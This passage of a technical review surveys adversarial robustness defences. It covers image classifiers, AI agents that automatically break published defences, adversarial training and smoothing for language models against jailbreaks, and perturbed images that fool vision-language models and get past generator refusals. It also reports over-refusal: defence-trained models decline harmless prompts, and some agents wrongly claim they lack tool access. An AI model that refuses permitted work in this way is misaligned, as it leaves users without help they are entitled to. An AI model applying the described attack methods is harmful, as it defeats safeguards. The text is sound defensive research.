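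These defences keep some robustness, but probably less than they would have without the dummy classes. In experiments by Gonçalves and colleagues, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with plain PGD training reached 44.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. The training settings differ, so the comparison is rough, but DUCAT's accuracy is almost 15 points lower, which suggests that it gained its clean accuracy by giving up robustness.

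### Purification, mixed resolutions and misleading scores

Diffusion purification, like diffusion denoising, cleans an image with a diffusion model before classifying it, but it has no certificate, so the evidence for its robustness consists of failed attacks. Strong attacks are hard to build because the gradient has to pass through many denoising steps, each with fresh noise. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) used attacks that approximated these gradients better and averaged them over the noise, and found considerably lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported.

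In *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* (2024), Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a network that processes an image at several resolutions at once and combines predictions from several of its layers. Perturbations made against it often looked to people like the target class, which many researchers take as a sign of real robustness. *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024) removed most of the reported robustness with standard adaptive techniques. The defence's randomness and its method of combining predictions had masked the gradients.

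Developers also still propose defences that mislead attackers on purpose. In October 2026, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues presented a wrapper for classifiers that people can reach only through an online service, in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*. Attackers who cannot see the network's weights can estimate its gradient from the probabilities it returns. The wrapper alters these probabilities slightly so that the estimated gradient points as far as possible from the true one. It always leaves the top class unchanged. Because it adds no randomness, attackers gain nothing by repeating a query and averaging the answers.

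Javeri and colleagues report that a wrapper that alters the network's output probabilities greatly reduced the success of several attacks that rely on them, including adaptive ones, without reducing clean accuracy. This is a narrower claim than white-box robustness, because the wrapper leaves the network unchanged and every adversarial example that fooled it still does. The wrapper may make attacks that rely on the probabilities harder, but attackers can avoid them by using only the top label or by making their examples on a substitute network.

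### Where adversarial training and certificates stand

Adversarial training on its own is the main uncertified defence that has withstood attacks designed to break it. AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by only three percentage points, and no later attack has come close to breaking it. Adversarial training produces an ordinary network with useful gradients, so there is no detector, random step or hidden output for an attacker to get around. Attackers can still search harder within the perturbation budget or use perturbations outside it. The evidence for the defence remains empirical, but it now includes many years of attempts to break it.

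Cohen and colleagues used randomized smoothing to certify 43% of CIFAR-10 test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Apart from a small allowance for sampling error, no attack within that radius, even one designed for this defence, can push the accuracy of their ideal smoothed classifier below 43%.

A valid certificate rules out adversarial examples inside its radius, so finding one there reveals a mistake in the certificate or in the prediction. Sampling error may have made the radius too large, or the system may have used too few noisy copies to identify the true winner. The code or the argument may also be wrong, as with the filtered votes that Khilji and colleagues examined.

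Adding noise does not provide this protection by itself. ME-Net and randomized smoothing both classify randomly altered copies of an image, and an attacker can average gradients over the randomness against both. For the Gaussian noise used in randomized smoothing, a proof limits how far any perturbation of a given length can shift the vote among the copies. ME-Net deletes pixels and reconstructs the image, and no such limit had been proved for that process. The evidence for its robustness was a list of failed attacks, so one better attack was enough to refute the claim that it was robust.

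### Handing the work to AI agents

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that people must design adaptive attacks by hand and that no automated tool could evaluate every defence. They were thinking of fixed programs such as AutoAttack. An agent built on a language model can read a defence's code and write a new attack for it, which is much closer to what the researchers did.

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested such agents on 51 implementations of research defences from 46 papers and on 24 teaching versions, which present published defences in short, clean code. The agent received the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It had to get the defence running, make it differentiable, try a one-step attack and then extend that to many steps. A defence counted as broken if its accuracy under attack fell below half its clean accuracy.

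| Agent's model | Research defences broken | Teaching versions broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11 of 51 | 13 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 of 51 | 18 of 24 |

The lower figure for research defences is uncertain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke six according to the main summary table, nine according to a caption, and seven according to the list of results for individual defences. In that list, all the agents together broke 14.

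Much of the difficulty was in the software. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defences to run in the required form and made 22 of them differentiable. Its one-step attack worked on 13 and its full attack on 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions missing from that version. When a defence masked its gradients, the agent could take steps but never found the right fix. Giving it the published paper describing a successful human attack made little difference.

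An agent's failure to break a defence is weak evidence that the defence works. The best attempt by an agent against Fort and Lakshminarayanan's ensemble lowered its accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.7%, although people had already broken it. Among purification defences, one fell from 86.5% to 6.4% accuracy, but another, based on a close relative of diffusion models, stayed at about 85%.

Some of the unbroken defences do work. The agents' best attacks left TRADES with 57.2% accuracy and two other adversarially trained networks with about 61%. Mądry and colleagues' network keeps 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly more than half its clean accuracy of 87.14%. Even a perfect attacker might not "break" such networks by the benchmark's rule, so the highest achievable score is probably well below 100%.

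Progress since then has been fast. In the July 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research defences and 79% of the teaching versions. The strongest combination of agents broke 37% and 87%. Opus 4 is now several generations old, so these figures probably understate what current agents can do.

Agents designed working attacks on more than a third of the research defences, which already rules out the strongest reading of the 2020 claim. The weaker reading, that no automatic test can show that a defence is robust, still holds. In *Claudini* (2026), agents with access to more than 30 existing attacks on language models developed better ones, and the paper proposes this kind of search as the minimum test for any new defence. For image defences, the 2025 agents cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, so developers can run them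 before publishing and save expert time for the defences the agents fail to break.

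## Applying the two methods to language and vision-language models

Adversarial training and randomized smoothing both rely on inputs that can change by tiny amounts, but text changes only in discrete steps. A language model reads a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can add, delete or replace a token but cannot alter it by 1%. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that Gaussian noise is therefore ill-defined for tokens.

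The number of changed characters is also a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. Adding two letters turns "safe" into "unsafe", while a complete rewording can leave the meaning of a request the same. Attackers often don't need to keep the change small. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get a reply that the developers trained the model not to give, and the prompt may end in a long string of gibberish. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the model will read.

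Searching for worst-case text is also slow. GCG, a widely used automated attack, appends a string of tokens to a harmful request. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), finding a 20-token string takes 500 steps, each with 512 queries to the model. That is 256,000 queries for one training example, whereas an image typically needs about ten gradient steps.

### Training on perturbed embeddings

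A language model's first layer turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. These numbers can change by any amount, so PGD works on them. Continuous adversarial training, which Xhonneux and colleagues proposed in 2024, perturbs the embeddings of harmful requests and trains the model to refuse anyway. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, give the objective as

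min over θ of { −a · E[ log p(r | e(x) + δ*) − log p(h | e(x) + δ*) ] − E[ log p(u | v) ] }

Here x is a harmful request, e(x) its embeddings, h a harmful reply and r a safe one. The perturbation δ* makes the harmful reply as likely as possible while moving each token's embedding by an ℓ2 distance of at most ε. The objective is the min-max one used for images, plus a term that trains the model to give the usual answer u to an ordinary prompt v. The weight a sets the balance between safety and usefulness.

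Fu and Wang used ε = 0.05 and a = 0.5. The harmful requests came from the HarmBench collection and the ordinary prompts from UltraChat, a large set of conversations. They trained only small add-on matrices in the embedding and attention layers, which took 13 to 17 minutes for models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The table gives results before and after training. PAIR is an attack in which another language model rewrites the request. The win rate is the share of replies to ordinary prompts that a judging model preferred to those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

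| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% → 12.6% | 64.4% → 7.8% | 76.9% → 36.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% → 7.4% | 56.0% → 12.2% | 91.0% → 15.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% → 23.6% | 24.2% → 13.4% | 86.7% → 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% → 3.4% | 41.8% → 5.0% | 86.0% → 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% → 20.6% | 46.2% → 15.2% | 91.1% → 77.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8% → 18.0% | 21.0% → 4.4% | 64.0% → 41.8% |

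The training included no jailbreak prompts, yet both attacks became much less successful on every model. Some models, especially Mistral-7B, became far less useful.

### Why changing embeddings can help against changed text

Perturbed embeddings generally match no real text, and a jailbreak suffix adds tokens rather than shifting existing ones, so it isn't obvious why this training should work. Fu and Wang studied the question in a much simpler model, a linear transformer that reads N solved examples of a regression problem and predicts the answer to one more. An attacker may change each of the last M examples by up to ρ. In training, the perturbations come later, after a matrix W has turned the examples into embeddings, and each has a size of at most ε. Fu and Wang proved that the error under attack is at most of the order of

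(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + a constant

The σᵢ are the singular values of W, the factors by which it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. The bound falls as the training perturbation ε grows. Intuitively, W turns an input change of size ρ into an embedding change of at most σ_max · ρ, where σ_max is the largest singular value. A model that withstands embedding changes of that size also withstands the input changes that cause them.

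The same theory suggests why adversarial training can make a model less useful. With W fixed, the solution that Fu and Wang derive moves every prediction towards zero as ε increases. A model that always outputs zero is stable under any perturbation but useless, and the constant in the bound allows for its error. The theory also assumes continuous inputs and analyses a simplified upper bound on the training loss. It shows how protection can carry over from embeddings to inputs, but it cannot predict how much a real language model will gain.

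According to the bound, W should have no very large or very small singular values, so Fu and Wang added a penalty on their spread. With the penalty, the win rate on Vicuna-7B rose from 36.7% to 65.1%, while GCG's success rate rose only from 12.6% to 16.4%. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, the win rate fell from 45.7% to 29.7%. The penalty may not explain the gains, because Fu and Wang also reduced the safety weight a from 0.5 to 0.1. Varying the penalty's strength between 0.2 and 1.0 produced no clear trend.

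### Giving hard examples more weight

Continuous training normally gives every harmful request equal weight, so a few on which the model is still vulnerable may have little influence. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, give more weight to the requests with the highest loss. Their method, WARDEN, minimises the worst average loss over all reweightings of the training data that stay within a fixed KL divergence of equal weights. The result is a weight for each request proportional to

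exp(L/T)

where L is its loss under attack and T controls how strongly the weights differ. Suppose three requests have losses of 1, 1 and 4. With T = 10, the third gets 40% of the weight. With T = 1, it gets 91%. WARDEN recalculates or learns T during training, and the attack on the embeddings stays the same.

The gains were largest with CAPO, a form of continuous training that uses no ordinary prompts and instead discourages large changes to the model's original behaviour. The version that recalculates T reduced the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 44.1% to 20.6% on Mistral-7B and from 22.6% to 12.1% on Zephyr-7B. The share of harmless queries answered fell only from 97.5% to 95% on Mistral-7B, but from 97.5% to 47.5% on Zephyr-7B. Zhang and colleagues describe the loss of utility as comparable to that of the original methods, which is clearly wrong for Zephyr-7B.

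The reweighting also helped when continuous training included ordinary prompts. On Mistral-7B, attack success fell from 10.0% to 5.8%, and the share of harmless queries answered fell from 100% to 95%. On Llama-3-8B, the version that learns T reduced attack success from 6.3% to zero, but the model answered only 65% of harmless queries. These tests used 40 harmful requests and 40 harmless queries, so a difference of a few percentage points reflects only a few prompts.

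### Training on perturbed activations

Latent adversarial training adds a vector to the activations at an intermediate layer, rather than to the input, to draw out a harmful reply, and trains the model to refuse despite it. The usual method chooses the vector that makes one particular harmful reply most likely. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* that these attacks are too alike, whereas real jailbreaks use role-play, computer code, other languages and many other methods.

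Their method needs no target reply. It adds many vectors v₁, …, v_K at an early layer and measures the shift cₖ that each causes at a later layer, averaged over a batch of harmful requests. It then chooses the vectors to maximise the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix C = [c₁, …, c_K]. This norm is large when the shifts are long and point in different directions. Two shifts of length 1 give a norm of 1.41 if they are identical and 2 if they are at right angles. The model then learns to refuse harmful requests under all the vectors and to keep its original answers to harmless requests.

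Chen and colleagues compared this with targeted latent training on three models. The jailbreak score below is the harmfulness of the replies, rated from 0 to 100 and averaged over seven attacks. Needless refusals are refusals of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

| Model and training | Jailbreak score | Needless refusals | Win rate against original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 29.4 | 5.6% | 50% |
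| Targeted | 10.2 | 21.5% | 47.5% |
| Target-free | 4.1 | 12.5% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 15.7 | 10.0% | 50% |
| Targeted | 6.6 | 38.4% | 46.3% |
| Target-free | 4.2 | 19.5% | 47.6% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 50.8 | 1.2% | 50% |
| Targeted | 12.7 | 4.7% | 47.0% |
| Target-free | 5.3 | 4.2% | 48.5% |

Target-free training was better on all three measures, though needless refusals were still about two to three times as common as in the original models. The true rate could be higher, since the training data included 1,000 borderline prompts from the same benchmark used to measure these refusals. The largest improvement over earlier methods was on an attack that disguises requests as code. On Qwen2.5-7B, target-free training lowered that attack's score from 23.3 to 6.3, while targeted training lowered it only to 19.9.

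A further experiment supports the emphasis on variety. Training with the 64 most dissimilar of 512 vectors gave about the same robustness as training with all 512, while training with a single targeted vector did much worse.

These results come from tests with existing attacks, so they may overstate the protection against an attacker who studies the defence. Nasr and colleagues defeated 12 published defences for language models, three of them based on training against attacks. Their attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the 12.

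### What defence training costs agents

Excessive refusal is a more serious problem for agents than for chatbots, because an agent that refuses to use its tools cannot do its tasks. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested models fine-tuned to resist prompt injection on 97 multi-step tasks, such as finding a file or making a bank transfer. The tasks contained no real attacks, but some of the tool outputs included attack-like phrases that Li and Zhao had inserted. StruQ trains a model to use markers to separate instructions from data. SecAlign and its successor, Meta SecAlign, train it to prefer safe replies over those that follow an injected instruction.

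| Model | Defence training | Valid first action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |

Many of these failures occurred on the first step, before the agent had read any outside text. StruQ models mostly produced commands that the software could not parse, while SecAlign models often replied that they had no access to tools. Repeated attempts then used up the ten steps allowed. Retrying sometimes worked, however. Llama-3-8B with StruQ failed its first step on 77% of tasks but still completed 80% of them.

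Li and Zhao conclude that current defence training makes agents fundamentally unreliable, but Meta SecAlign is a clear exception. It completed only one percentage point fewer tasks than the undefended model, although that model was the older Llama-3-8B. The study covers training on written examples of attacks, so it is only indirect evidence about training on perturbed embeddings or activations.

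Li and Zhao also assembled 289 difficult attacks and 61 harmless technical texts. Llama-3-8B refused 82.7% of the attacks without defence training, 37.4% with StruQ and 26.7% with SecAlign. It refused none of the harmless texts without defence training, but 70.5% with StruQ and 24.6% with SecAlign. They attribute both changes to models learning to recognise suspicious words rather than threats. The attack figures may understate the defences' effectiveness, because the test counts only refusals as successes. An agent that ignores an injected instruction and continues with the user's task has also resisted the attack.

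### Random character changes and a vote

Smoothing needs a form of random noise that makes sense for text. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, change random characters instead:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and change a share q of the characters in each. The changes can be insertions, replacements at scattered positions, or replacement of one continuous block.
2. Run the language model on every copy and judge whether each reply is harmful.
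3. Take a majority vote, then return one of the replies that agrees with it.

SmoothLLM works because the strings that GCG and similar attacks produce are fragile. For some kinds of change, altering 10% of a string's characters reduced the attack's success rate to below 1%. SmoothLLM needs no retraining, but each answer takes N runs of the model, and answers to ordinary prompts get somewhat worse because the model reads those prompts with altered characters.

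The certificate assumes that an attack string is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails exactly when at least k characters of the string have changed. Suppose the prompt has m characters, m_S of them in the attack string, and the defence replaces M characters at random positions. The chance that one copy is harmless is then

α = Σ from i = k to min(M, m_S) of C(m_S, i) · C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M)

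where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. The defence succeeds if at least half of the N copies are harmless, which has the probability

Σ from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N of C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)^(N−t)

If a 240-character prompt contains a 100-character attack string, and M = 24 and k = 6, then α is about 0.978. With ten copies, the vote would fail about once in 40 million attempts.

SmoothLLM's guarantee is much weaker than it looks because, unlike the Gaussian certificate, it assumes that changing a few characters in the prompt will make the attack fail. It does not apply to attacks that still work after these changes. A persuasive request in plain English, for example, may still work with a few typing errors.

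Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama2 and Vicuna, both with 7 billion weights. As more characters changed, attack success declined gradually and did not fall to zero. For scattered replacements on Llama2, they fitted the success rate of GCG as

0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

They therefore allow an attack to succeed with probability up to ε after k or more changes, which multiplies the lower bound on α by 1 − ε. With ε = 0.05, the fitted curve gives k = 6. In the example above, α is then at least 0.929, and a vote among ten copies fails about once in 50,000 attempts.

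Even this figure is probably too optimistic, because ε is an average over many prompts and the formula treats it as the risk for each one. Suppose 5% of attack strings survive almost any change and the rest never do. The average is still 5%, but the vote will fail on nearly all of the resistant strings however many copies it uses, so the overall failure rate would be about 5%, not one in 50,000. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that attackers do not adapt to the defence, and note that PAIR's prompts need more changes than GCG's.

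### Deleting tokens and checking what remains

Erase-and-check, another method from 2023, gives a guarantee without random noise. It needs a safety filter, a classifier that labels text harmful or harmless. The system deletes tokens from the prompt, runs the filter on the full prompt and every shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

Suppose an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request. The system runs a filter on the full prompt and on each version with the last 1 to 20 tokens removed. One of these is the original request, so if the filter flags that request, the system flags the attacked prompt, whatever tokens were added. The system therefore catches at least as large a share of harmful requests under such an attack as the filter catches without one.

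The guarantee covers only added tokens, up to the chosen limit. A harmful request may still get past the filter if it is reworded, or if the filter already misses it without any added tokens. Harmless prompts are also more likely to be rejected, since a single mistaken flag is enough.

The number of filter runs depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a 100-token prompt:

| Tokens the attacker may add | Filter runs |
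|---|---|
| Up to 20 at the end | 21 |
| Up to 20 in one block anywhere | 1,811 |
| Up to 3 at scattered positions | 166,751 |
| Up to 20 at scattered positions | More than 10²⁰ |

Robey and colleagues think that a filter that runs on parts of a prompt is intractable for most jailbreaks, because the computation it needs grows with the prompt's length. Their judgement is too harsh for short adversarial suffixes but correct for adversarial tokens scattered through the prompt.

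### Adversarial images against vision-language models

Vision-language models accept images as well as text, so attackers can add small perturbations to the images in the usual way. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, May 2026) tested perturbed images on six commercial or openly released models. It used ordinary PGD on public image-recognition models to make the perturbations, normally with a budget of 8/255, and did not have access to the weights of the systems under attack.

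One test used eight photographs of well-known historical events, altered so that a model would consider them fake. Another used pictures of ten celebrities, each altered so that a model would mistake the person for one of the other nine. GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 decline to identify people, so the second test excluded them.

| Model | Called a real event fake | Named the attacker's chosen person | Failed to name the real person |
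|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 100% | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5% | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | – | – |

The Gemini row combines two versions, Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview in the first test and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the second.

The attacks also defeated safety filters. Three image generators had refused to redraw ten explicit pictures as cartoons, but they accepted 70% to 100% of the requests when the pictures were perturbed to resemble toys. Under another attack, five of six models wrongly described a medicine known to cause birth defects as safe in pregnancy. It needed a larger budget of 32/255, because the models could read the text on the packet. For the celebrity pictures, a budget of 4/255 almost never produced the name the attacker wanted.

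Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not prevent these errors. The model's answer follows its rules and matches its reading of the image, but that reading is wrong. The defence has to make the model's perception robust, which was the original purpose of adversarial training and randomized smoothing.

Zhang and colleagues judged both methods from earlier research and did not test either on these systems. They accept that adversarial training improves robustness in tests, but object that it scales poorly with model size, does not protect against other kinds of attack and lowers clean accuracy. They accept that randomized smoothing provides proofs of robustness, but say that the radii it certifies are typically smaller than changes people cannot see, and that it requires too much computation.

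Their objection to smoothing is well founded at this budget. Covering it on a 224 × 224 picture would take a certified ℓ2 radius of 12.2, while Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet certificates extend to about 3. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that certificates also need tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy copies of each input, which is impractical when a large model has to write an answer for every copy. It studies how the certified radius and accuracy depend on the number of copies. With Gaussian noise, using 1,000 copies instead of 100,000 would lower the largest possible radius by just over a third.

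AdvXL's gains from training on more than a billion images make it less certain that adversarial training scales poorly. Training the image-processing part of a vision-language model this way would be expensive, but the May 2026 results do not show that it would fail.
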